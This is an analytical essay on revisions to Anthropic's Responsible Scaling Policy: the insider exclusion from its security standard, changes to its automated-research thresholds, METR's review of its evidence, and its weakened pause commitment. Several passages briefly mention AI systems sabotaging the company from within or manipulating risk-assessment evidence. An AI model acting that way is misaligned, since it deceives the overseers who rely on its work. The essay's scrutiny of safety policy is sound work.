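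The danger Anthropic has in mind at AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, is an AI system that sabotages the company from within. Anthropic argues that this danger generally does not depend on stolen weights.

That reason would also count against requiring the ASL-3 Security Standard at AI R&D-4 at all. It is the only numbered standard that Anthropic attaches to this threshold, and the test for meeting it is protection against theft of the weights, which would be of little use if theft hardly matters there. If theft does matter, Anthropic needed to explain why theft by insiders matters less than theft by criminals or corporate spies, who remain in scope. Some security controls might also restrain a misbehaving AI system, but such a system would be working on the company's own machines, in much the same position as the employees Anthropic had just excluded.

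### Greenblatt's objections to the reasons

Greenblatt noted that Anthropic had not explained what "systems that process model weights" were or what fraction of employees could access them. His first guess was that the phrase covers anyone who can work with the weights without going through a trusted, restricted interface. If so, the exclusion could apply to a large share of the technical staff, and the edit would greatly reduce the required security.

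Organised criminals remain in scope, but they can act through an employee's access. Greenblatt also doubted that Anthropic could be "highly protected" against criminals who obtain an engineer's access if it does not have to guard against what its engineers could do. The policy text does not resolve this. Anthropic could answer that criminal groups remain in scope however they get in. It would then still have to protect much of the same access, and the exclusion would save it less work than it seems to.

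Greenblatt thought the change would also make it harder for staff to assess the company's security and to complain about it in terms their colleagues would recognise. Security-minded employees can judge the protections by asking themselves how easily they could take the weights, but once the standard no longer covers them, concluding that it would be easy doesn't reveal a violation. Version 2.2 keeps a channel for anonymous reports of non-compliance, but that channel is less useful when the rule is looser and its key phrase is undefined.

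Greenblatt agreed with much of Anthropic's view on weapons and was "somewhat sympathetic" to the idea that security is not very important at the CBRN-3 level. But he cautioned that people with no interest in weapons may want to steal a model because it is commercially valuable. The model could then spread widely, and the danger would grow as people learned to get more out of it.

He disagreed much more strongly about AI research. A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job is also fast and cheap, and better than people at some narrow tasks. Greenblatt guessed that a model just past the threshold would make AI research about 1.5 times as fast, and he thought *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of AI progress, would put the figure at about two times. The danger he described comes entirely from theft, because a hostile or less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own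 work.

The argument is stronger because ASL-3 security must be sufficient for every model from AI R&D-4 until AI R&D-5, the threshold for dramatic acceleration, where Anthropic requires better security. Greenblatt estimated that Anthropic might not need ASL-4 security until AI systems made research roughly five times as fast, and that delays in measuring the effect could postpone it further. A standard that seems adequate when research is 1.5 times as fast would therefore still apply when it is three or four times as fast and a stolen model would be worth far more to a thief. He suggested that AI R&D-4 should trigger ASL-4 security instead.

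Greenblatt added that even ASL-4 security would not stop a determined state. Anthropic had promised that this level of security would stop state-level thieves, so he was either reading the promise narrowly or doubting that the company could keep it.

For AI R&D-4, Anthropic described only sabotage inside the company in its changelog and did not address what other developers could do with a copy of the model. Greenblatt has the stronger argument on the AI research threshold. The two sides differ little on weapons, and a reader who cares only about CBRN-3 could accept the change.

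### What the timing suggested

Once Anthropic can no longer rule out that a model needs ASL-3 security, it must have that security or adequate interim measures in place, or restrict the model. Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had measures ready that met the new standard but not the old one, because he saw no other reason to change the standard at that moment. If the company concluded before 14 May that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 security for Opus 4, it might have been out of compliance from the date of that conclusion until the edit took effect.

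He also gave several innocent explanations:

- Anthropic may have met the old standard temporarily, with measures too costly to keep up. It could also have kept the weights only in secure storage until the rule changed.
- A late security review may have found a weakness, and Anthropic may have covered it with temporary measures until the amendment.
- Anthropic may have reached its conclusion about the model only after 14 May, in which case the old standard never applied to Opus 4.

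Greenblatt hoped the last explanation was wrong. It would mean that Anthropic made the decision no more than eight days before the release. He thought it would be especially bad if Anthropic had delayed its tests until the security standard was lower.

Anthropic's own account adds some evidence on both sides. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company says that after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet it decided to apply the stronger protections to its next most advanced model, whether or not it had established that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before they were required. This makes it less likely that Anthropic was surprised by Opus 4 and had no safeguards prepared. But it also means that Anthropic had been working towards the old standard for some time. It had revised the policy on 31 March without changing the exclusion.

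Anthropic did not change its description of CBRN-3 or AI R&D-4 between 31 March and 14 May, so it could have made the changelog's arguments just as well in March. Something else must have prompted the edit. The most natural explanation is that the people implementing the standard found the old footnote too hard or too expensive to satisfy. That would support half of Greenblatt's suspicion, but it would not show a breach, since a company can discover that a rule is impractical before the rule applies to it.

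Doubt was enough to oblige Anthropic to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4, so it doesn't help Anthropic either that its announcement described doing so as erring on the side of caution. The missing fact is when Anthropic concluded that it could not remove the doubt.

Outsiders had no way to find out, because version 2.2 requires the company to share its plan for interim measures with its Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but not to publish it. The company also promises to release information "periodically" about reports of possible non-compliance, but sets no deadline. In October 2024 Anthropic did this voluntarily and in useful detail, listing several ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. By late May 2026 its policy page had no comparable entry about security in May 2025. This is only weak evidence that no breach occurred, because the company might have judged an incident too minor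 to publish or never investigated it as a possible breach.

Greenblatt concluded that the public had to trust Anthropic a great deal to rule out non-compliance, though he did not claim to have proved anything. He thought this was a bad situation even if the company had done nothing wrong. He wanted more outside visibility, auditing and public risk assessment before anyone relied on such policies.

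He did not think a temporary lapse in Opus 4's security would have been a very big deal, and he noted that the CBRN-3 decision already included some caution. He estimated that current models with no safeguards at all would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year, which is serious but far from the end of humanity. He praised Anthropic for keeping a public page of changes and explaining them. His criticism was possible partly because Anthropic had published a standard specific enough for him to tell that it had been weakened. He wrote that other companies have worse security commitments. He thought OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to need ASL-3 protections, and had much worse ones.

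### Replies to Greenblatt

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum defended late changes in principle. When nobody understands a risk well in advance, a company may learn the most just before the decision, and may then honestly conclude that a lower standard is enough. Since a voluntary policy relies on each company's own judgement, this should happen sometimes even when that judgement is unbiased. The commenter accepted that outsiders can hardly tell an honest revision from a convenient one, but saw this as a reason to want something other than voluntary policies. The commenter valued the policy for showing how the company is thinking, and thought it provides less assurance than people suppose.

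Greenblatt answered that publishing a policy also lets people comment before it applies and press for a better one, and that a last-minute change removes that chance. He did not want to forbid such changes, but thought people should see them as somewhat bad by default, particularly without a satisfactory explanation. The commenter largely agreed and suggested that companies set a period for public comment before a change takes effect. Anthropic's amendment was already in force when the eight days began, and eight days would have been a short comment period even if Anthropic had invited comments.

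A harsher LessWrong commenter saw the episode as confirmation that such policies are public relations, which companies rewrite whenever they get in the way of a release. Greenblatt partly agreed, since he expected the more subjective requirements to depend on what Anthropic's leaders find reasonable. But he did not believe that its employees saw the policy as a pretence. He also thought that security requirements written in advance could be useful even if Anthropic missed them, because they would set expectations and make it harder for investors to push for lower spending.

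Another reader asked why a company that invests so much in safety would resist stronger security. Greenblatt replied that security is difficult and slows research. A strict regime might require a second person to inspect all code a researcher wants to run on the weights, or cut the office off from the internet. As in his original argument, he considered the new standard defensible for the weapons threshold but too weak for AI research.

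### Whether cloud companies' staff are insiders

Anthropic employees discussed the exclusion publicly at greater length in November 2025, in reply to Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong. He published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host its models. Zach Stein-Perlman had raised the same concern more than two months earlier, and Habryka had sent Anthropic an early version of his argument.

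Habryka's argument starts from the list of groups the standard must protect against, which includes "corporate espionage teams". Anthropic's models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and now Microsoft, all of which compete with Anthropic in AI. Habryka argued that if executives at one of these companies ordered it, a capable team with control of the buildings and machines could obtain the weights. Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against corporate spies, so if he was right, it was probably breaking its promise.

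Anthropic might still have met its security standard if either of two exclusions covered the cloud companies. The first exclusion covers about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Habryka thought the cloud companies did not belong in this group, because a list of every organisation with their level of skill would be much longer than ten. The second covers sophisticated insiders, and it applies only if people at Amazon or Google count as insiders. Habryka took the word to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors.

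The wording supports him. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", so a reader would expect it to divide that group, not to bring in the staff of other companies. A separate clause on partners requires Anthropic to explain in writing how models hosted by another company satisfy the same criteria, and does not reduce the protection required on a partner's machines. On the other hand, the footnote refers to "an insider", not "an employee", and defines a sophisticated insider only by access to systems, which many data-centre staff presumably have.

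Habryka's complaint was that Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attackers, whether or not they were likely to attack. He did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless, and was unsure whether good security at Anthropic was even good for the world. He estimated a chance of about 6 per cent that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk within the next year.

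### Anthropic's answers

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners. Habryka accepted that this would put Anthropic in compliance if it meant that not even a cloud company's executives could get the weights, and asked Clinton to confirm that it did. According to Habryka, Clinton replied in a brief email that the May amendment, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

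Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, publicly made the same argument. He wrote that the threat Habryka described was out of scope, as the May amendment made clear, and he doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners. He cited the definition of "insider" from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which he thought supported his broader reading. He argued that people with authorised access are hard to guard against for similar reasons whoever employs them, and that a company has its own motives to limit their number and vet them well. He admitted that his reading might be the unusual one.

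Habryka replied that he had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some background in security, and that nobody outside Anthropic read the word as Karnofsky did. He also cited answers from Claude and Google's Gemini that supported his reading, but these add little to what the text shows. Another commenter searched the RAND report on protecting model weights, which Anthropic names in the policy as guidance, and found one phrase that gives company employees as an example of insiders. That implies there are others, but almost everywhere else the report mentions only employees.

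Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the people he had asked had expected 50 to 100. He did not show how he reached either figure. But the gap matters because Anthropic's original reason for the change was that only a "relatively small number of employees" could steal a model. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a one in 10,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one attempt a year is then between 0.5 and 1 per cent with 50 to 100 people, and between 18 and 26 per cent with 2,000 to 3,000.

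Karnofsky disputed the larger figure. He did not believe that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and he thought fewer people met the definition outside the company than inside it. Habryka pointed out that the footnote refers to access to systems that process the weights, which is much broader than authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky then conceded that he had been thinking of authorised access, and that he was "not sure (even after asking around)" why Anthropic had worded it differently.

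That concession changed Anthropic's defence. If only people with authorised access count as sophisticated insiders, the exclusion doesn't cover a data-centre manager who can reach the machines but isn't authorised to access the weights, so Anthropic has to protect against him.

| Reading of "sophisticated insider" | Cloud staff who can reach the machines without authorised access to the weights | Cloud staff with authorised access to the weights |
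|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff and contractors only (Habryka) | In scope | In scope |
| Anyone, at any company, with access to the systems (the footnote's words, read broadly) | Excluded | Excluded |
| Anyone, at any company, with authorised access to the weights (Karnofsky) | In scope | Excluded |

Karnofsky accepted this consequence. His impression was that Anthropic is highly protected against the groups in scope, among which he counted partners' employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. He believed the company was broadly in line with the letter and spirit of the standard. He said the decision was not his and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. He added that excluding a group from the standard does not mean Anthropic would treat a theft by someone in that group as unimportant.

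So Anthropic's representatives had given two different defences. The first was that the standard did not cover these people, and the second was that it covered most of them and Anthropic met it. The second is the better defence because it fits the list of groups in scope, but only Anthropic and its partners can check the facts it depends on. Anthropic's May 2025 report had already claimed that its partners had equivalent protections, without giving outsiders a way to confirm this.

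A commenter partly supported Anthropic, noting that Amazon designs its cloud systems so that none of its own staff can read a customer's data, and that NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. Habryka was not persuaded that such designs hold against people with full control of the hardware. He cited an Anthropic paper on what data centres would need for that kind of assurance, and took it as an admission that they do not yet have it. This inference is weaker than he suggests, because Anthropic could recommend better protection for future models while believing that its present protection meets the lower current standard, which requires strong protection but not certainty.

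### How the dispute ended

Habryka suggested three ways to repair the policy. He preferred that Anthropic openly exclude the major cloud companies. It could also choose a word other than "insider" for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define "insider". He thought it perfectly acceptable for Anthropic not to promise protection against its largest American competitors, as long as it said so.

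Karnofsky agreed to argue for a clarification or revision in the next version. He also concluded from the episode that the policy probably contained too much specific detail, because nobody could be confident in advance which protections would matter. Habryka instead thought that Anthropic could have avoided the problem by writing more clearly, whatever level of detail it chose.

Habryka and Karnofsky did not settle whether Anthropic was meeting its standard. Habryka still thought it unlikely, though he reduced his estimate of the people with both the opportunity and the motive to hundreds, or perhaps tens. He offered odds of about 75 per cent that a neutral third party would accept his reading of "insider", and Karnofsky remained unconvinced. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive resolves unintended ambiguities, and neither published a ruling in the discussion.

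The footnote stayed in force unchanged until version 3.0 replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's summaries of that version and of the next three amendments do not mention insiders. After the rewrite, Karnofsky credited the earlier policy with driving a company-wide effort on ASL-3 security, above all on limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Habryka replied that some of the ASL-3 security text had never been achievable, and that he had warned Anthropic's staff for years that they were promising too much. Both can be right, since a target a company cannot fully meet may still make it work harder on security. But outsiders who took the target to describe the protection in place would have overestimated how safe the weights were.

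## The threshold for automated AI research

Greenblatt's strongest objection to the insider exclusion concerned models that can do AI research. Anthropic added a threshold for such models in October 2024 because it feared they could make AI advance faster than the company could assess the risks. It also thought the threshold might give early warning that AI could automate research in other fields. By July 2026 it had revised the threshold four times.

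Some of the revisions cleared up ambiguities. But in February 2026 Anthropic removed the lower of two thresholds, two weeks after admitting it was becoming hard to show its models were below that threshold. In July it raised the remaining threshold in more cases than its changelog describes.

| Version | What counts as crossing |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | A model can either "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" or do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for Anthropic |
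| 2.1 and 2.2 | The same two abilities, now separate thresholds: AI R&D-4 for the researcher's job and AI R&D-5 for the acceleration |
| 3.0 | A model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1 | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", or AI progress runs at double the rate expected without AI's help and "could lead to even greater acceleration" |
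| 3.4 | The same, except that progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate of the past, and the trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" |

Anthropic's summaries of versions 3.2 and 3.3 list no change to this threshold.

### One threshold becomes two

In version 2.0, Anthropic defined "dramatic acceleration" as two years of average growth in the effective training compute of the world's most capable model happening in one year. It based the average on the period from early 2018 to early 2024, when it estimated that effective compute grew 35-fold a year. Two years at that rate is 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

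The 35-fold yearly average is inexact because it includes an informal threefold estimate for gains made after training, which Anthropic's definition of Effective Compute leaves out. Without those gains, the average is about 11.8-fold a year and the threshold about 138-fold. The threshold also applied whatever caused the rise in Effective Compute, so a company could have crossed it by buying enough chips, without any AI doing research.

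The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) records that the company split the threshold into two levels, but it does not mention another edit. Under version 2.0, staff would judge whether a model could do the entry-level job "by performance on representative tasks". Version 2.1 removes those words without adding another measure. The removal mattered in 2026, when Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey.

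At first, Anthropic could rule out both thresholds without measuring either ability directly, by showing that a model had not reached the checkpoint for two- to eight-hour software tasks. Later, it had to test for the thresholds themselves. In the 2025 debate over Claude Opus 4, a LessWrong commenter wished that Anthropic had put AI R&D-4 at the checkpoint, so that the company would have practised applying its safeguards before it had an endless supply of automated researchers.

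### February 2026: the lower threshold disappears

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. For this reason, it had already promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to publish a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. These reports assess the danger that a model will work against the people relying on it. Anthropic published the one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as the announcement.

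Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both thresholds with one. GovAI points out that the new threshold, compressing two years of progress into one, was Anthropic's previous definition of AI R&D-5. A model that could do an entry-level researcher's whole job no longer crossed any threshold for automated research.

Of all the revisions, this one looks most like Anthropic moving a threshold as its models approached it. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat a model as over a threshold if it could not rule that out. If ruling out AI R&D-4 had kept getting harder, Anthropic would have had to treat a later model as over that threshold because of uncertainty alone.

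However, crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold would have required fairly little new work from Anthropic. ASL-3 security was already in place, so the main new duty would have been to argue in writing that the company had dealt with the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. The sabotage reports already contained much of that argument, and version 3.0 added a separate category for AI systems with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Rewriting the whole policy also probably took much longer than two weeks. Anthropic therefore probably did not rewrite the policy mainly to escape AI R&D-4, but the rewrite did release it from an obligation it might soon have had to meet.

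GovAI's analysts call the new threshold a very high bar but do not accuse Anthropic of moving it. They note that Anthropic no longer commits to the written case, although its Risk Reports may include some of the same analysis. They also recount one of the company's reasons for the rewrite, which is that the burdensome consequences of declaring a threshold crossed had given it an incentive not to do so. That reason applies better to AI R&D-5, which required protection against theft by states, than to AI R&D-4.

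### The evidence on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's first Risk Report, also from February 2026, concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR examined the argument in spring 2026 with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

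Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show how far it was from the threshold. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, asking them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 per cent, so all 16 could have put the chance at 40 per cent and still given the most reassuring answer.

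Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement and dropped the objection from its updated review.

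METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five respondents, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It pointed out that following up only the worrying answers can bias the result. Staff also read in the survey's title and introduction that their answers would help to rule ASL-4 in or out. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option for probabilities below 1 per cent. It also suggested watching for earlier signs of acceleration, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency and in spending on AI research.

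Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR's most important objection was that AI progress could accelerate dramatically before AI reached that point. If AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, research could go much faster without being fully automated. A survey about replacing one entry-level employee cannot rule this out. The survey suited version 3.0 especially poorly, because that version's threshold depended on the speed of progress rather than on whether AI could do an employee's job.

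METR accepted that the risk was low largely because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. That is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic will not have such evidence when it decides whether to release a new model. METR's conclusion also does not extend to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. The review was a pilot, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but it let METR publish these criticisms without redactions.

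Zinner quotes a prospectus amendment in which Anthropic has declared the threshold met by November 2026. This cannot be an actual finding, because in early October 2026 that month had not yet arrived.

### Version 3.1: faster progress or more productive researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic explained that readers could take the wording of version 3.0 in two ways. A model might cross the threshold by doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, or merely by doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said it meant the rate of progress.

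An example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) shows why the difference is large. It assumes that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which makes a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one. Because the gains multiply, the effective scaleup for that year would be about 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

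If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic improvement while computing power grows as usual, algorithms improve ninefold and computing power threefold. The combined gain is 27-fold, or one and a half times the normal rate of progress. To reach 81-fold with the same growth in computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, three times their usual pace. Doubling researchers' productivity might not double the pace of algorithmic work, since experiments also need computing power. Anthropic therefore chose the reading of "two years of AI progress" that is much harder to satisfy, though it was also the more natural one.

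On its policy page, Anthropic called the update minor and said it did not significantly change the substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold. It had added the replacement of its whole research staff as a separate way to cross the threshold, and it now required a plausible link between faster progress and automation. This requirement fixed a problem with the old threshold, which a large purchase of chips could trigger.

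Anthropic also stopped using 2018 to 2024 as the baseline. Version 3.1 instead compares progress with the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". This is closer to what the company wants to know, but nobody can observe that rate, so the comparison depends on Anthropic's judgement. Outsiders could estimate the old baseline from public data.

### The test in version 3.4

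Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its models cross the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times what those employees cost. Models that do everything except choose the direction of research would not qualify. This threshold is far more demanding than AI R&D-4, which concerned one entry-level job.

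They could still cross the threshold through faster progress, which has four conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at least twice as fast as they would without significant contributions from AI.
- That rate is also at least twice the fastest that Anthropic has observed over three or more model generations without such contributions.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, computing power or general productivity.
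- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

As written, this part of the test answers METR's objection about acceleration before full automation. Anthropic can act on a forecast and needs only a plausible link to automation. But Anthropic does not say how it will measure the advance of AI capabilities as a whole. The 81-fold figure illustrates the arithmetic and is not a fixed cutoff, so outsiders cannot calculate whether the threshold has been met.

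### The case that version 3.4 leaves out

AI might contribute a great deal to research while the overall pace of progress stays the same. This could happen if growth in computing power slowed, or new ideas became harder to find, while AI tools made researchers faster. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold.

Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, but it admits that this has been difficult to define. It reasons that a slowdown from other causes might go on cancelling out the speed-up from AI, and that a steady pace could then be a better forecast than a runaway one.

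The following cases use invented rates, including past progress of ninefold a year. They assume that automation explains the difference between expected and actual progress.

| Expected without AI | Actual progress | Compared with expected rate | Compared with past record | Meets the doubling conditions in 3.1 | Meets them in 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9x a year | 81x a year | Double | Double | Yes | Yes |
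| 3x a year | 9x a year | Double | Equal | Yes | No |
| 3x a year | 27x a year | Triple | One and a half times | Yes | No |

The second row is the case Anthropic describes. Version 3.1 was unclear about it, because it required double the expected rate but also referred to "even greater acceleration", which suggests that progress must already be speeding up. Clarifying this was legitimate, and the added baseline has the advantage that Anthropic can observe it.

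Excluding the third row is harder to justify. Here AI has tripled the rate of progress, which is now higher than ever and still rising, yet the threshold has not been met. The Anthropic changelog gives constant or slowing progress as the main issue behind the revision and does not mention that the new baseline also excludes cases like this one. That explanation does not fit such cases well, because AI is no longer merely making up for a slowdown. Anthropic could have excluded only the second row by requiring progress to be clearly faster than the past record, rather than twice as fast.

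The reason is also incomplete for the second row, because some dangers depend on how much work AI does rather than on the overall pace of progress. Anthropic warns that, at this threshold, AI systems may perform much of the research behind its risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. That would be just as worrying if progress continued at its ordinary pace. A thief with more computing power might also get much faster progress from the same model. Anthropic's separate category for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers part of the first danger, but neither that category nor the constant-progress rule covers theft.

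There is little outside commentary on versions 3.1 and 3.4. GovAI's comparison covers version 3.0, and METR assessed Anthropic's evidence rather than its wording. Judging by the texts, version 3.1 mostly clarified the existing idea, while version 3.4 clarified one case and made the threshold harder to reach in others. Nothing in the texts shows that Anthropic made the July change because a model was about to cross the threshold.

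### What crossing the threshold triggers

| Threshold | Protection against theft | Case about models pursuing misaligned goals |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | At least ASL-3 security; Anthropic expected to need protection against states | Expected |
| AI R&D-4 in 2.1 and 2.2 | ASL-3 security | Required |
| AI R&D-5 in 2.1 and 2.2 | At least ASL-4 security, to stop states | Expected |
| 3.0 to 3.4 | Ambitious research projects on security; protection against states recommended for the industry | Recommended for the industry |

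In March 2025, version 2.1 split the threshold into AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, making some requirements stricter and relaxing others. In version 2.0, Anthropic expected to need protection against states for the whole threshold, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". Version 2.1 made that protection a firm minimum for AI R&D-5 but dropped the expectation for AI R&D-4. It also made the case about misaligned goals a firm requirement at AI R&D-4. The 2.x versions also required Anthropic to restrict a model if neither the required safeguards nor adequate interim measures were ready.

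Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans to finish its security research projects, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, and assess its models' alignment systematically. It also wants its own testers to be better at finding jailbreaks than participants in its public bug bounty programme. These plans are useful, but some do not depend on reaching the threshold. Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April 2026.

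The recommendations for the industry are much stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing its model would not make even attackers backed by leading states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It should also ensure that malicious insiders with the highest level of access, explicitly including the chief executive, gain no significant help. In May 2025 Anthropic had excluded most people with access to the weights from the threats its own security standard covered. It now recommends that every developer protect against such people, but does not promise to do so alone.

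A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable". If Anthropic's Risk Report on such a model leaves out information that outsiders would need to judge the risk, at least one external reviewer must examine a nearly complete version. The label also activates commitments that depend on what competitors do. In its summary of company plans, Anthropic describes Risk Reports at this threshold as subject to external review without mentioning the condition about redactions. But according to a footnote, the summary adds no separate commitments, so the narrower rule applies. Without major redactions, Anthropic could cross the threshold and not have to get an outside review unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asked for one.

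## The promise to pause

A threshold constrains Anthropic only if the company holds back when a model crosses it before the safeguards are ready. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause in that case. In 2024 it allowed interim measures instead, though it kept a rule that could stop training. Since February 2026 it has promised to delay only in certain competitive situations, because it believes a developer that pauses alone could make the world less safe. Outside readers mostly accept that the old promise was unworkable, but they disagree about what Anthropic owes the people who believed it and what other companies will do now.

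### The 2023 promise

In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could follow the safety procedures for their level. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the sentence, which appeared in bold on the second page. The commitment applied to every safety level, including those Anthropic had not yet defined, and set no limit on how long a pause could last.

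Anthropic allowed itself a narrow exception that depended on other developers. According to GovAI, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence. A rival that was merely ahead or somewhat less careful would not have qualified.

### Interim measures and the training rule

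Under versions 2.0 to 2.2, if a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic cannot put in place immediately, the company must "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" (version 2.2). It does this through interim measures, which must give the same assurance as the ASL-3 safeguards.

Suppose Anthropic finds that a model needs ASL-3 security and expects the full standard to take another three months. Version 1.0 required it to stop training the model for that time, while version 2.0 allowed it to move the weights to an isolated network and keep them there.

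Under the policy, Anthropic cannot train a model as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security until that security standard is in place. Staff must compare each model in pretraining with the existing one, and training will pause if the new model matches it. The rule requires the standard itself, so on a plain reading interim measures are not enough to restart training. Version 2.2 still contains this rule.

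Zhu reads version 2.0 as a silent weakening of the pause. "Weakening" is fair for only part of the promise. Interim measures made it easier to keep and deploy a model whose safeguards were late, but Anthropic kept a firm rule for training and described more exactly how staff would apply it. Zhu's label covers any loosening, so it doesn't imply that the pause had lost its force.

The training rule has two limits that the 2023 sentence did not have. It can stop a model only by comparing it with one that Anthropic has already identified as needing ASL-3 security, so the first model to cross the threshold could do so in the middle of training without triggering the rule. The rule also covers only ASL-3, so it had no further effect once Anthropic had that standard in place in May 2025. Any pause at a higher level would have had to follow from the policy's general promise not to train dangerous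 models without adequate safeguards, and from the safeguards listed for each threshold.

The exception for competitors was a larger weakening. In version 2.0, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its own safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a Capability Threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate. This clause allows the company to reduce the level of assurance, which interim measures must preserve, and its trigger is much more likely than the emergency described in 2023.

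The changelog supports Zhu's claim about the silence. In the entry for version 2.0, Anthropic mentions neither the interim measures nor the broader exception, and writes that it is "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. A reader who relied on that sentence would have concluded that nothing about the pause had changed, though one could argue that it counts as partial disclosure because it names the commitment.

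| | Version 1.0 | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must hold back | Safety procedures lag behind a model's level | For storage and deployment, no adequate safeguard or interim measure exists; for training, a model matches one that needs ASL-3 security and the standard is missing | A highly capable model is involved and one of two competitive situations applies |
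| Effect of careless rivals | None, short of an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | The duty to delay usually does not arise |
| When the delay ends | The safeguards are ready | The safeguards are ready | Anthropic meets the relevant standard, or loses its lead |

### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason for the 2026 rewrite, given in the introduction to version 3.0, is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to build safeguards while the others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

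A pause by one developer increases the total risk only if it raises the risk from the others by more than it removes. To use invented figures, suppose five developers each add two percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for a total of 10 per cent. If one of them pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 8 per cent. But suppose that company had been making the others safer through its research and its influence on policy. If each of the other four adds 2.75 points after the pause, the total rises to 11 per cent.

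So the argument depends on whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces other companies' risk by more than its own models add. Anthropic estimates neither. Its best evidence, given in its announcement of version 3.0, is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such frameworks. But Anthropic had that influence while it was promising to pause, so this history supports the value of a leading developer with strict commitments at least as well as the value of one without them. Mowshowitz draws a similar lesson, that commitments had been good for safety when there were serious consequences for breaking them.

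Anthropic recognises a further difficulty when it calls this a collective action problem. Each of the five developers can argue that its own two percentage points are a small part of the total risk and that stopping would only help its rivals. If they all do, the risk stays at 10 per cent even if all five would prefer a joint pause.

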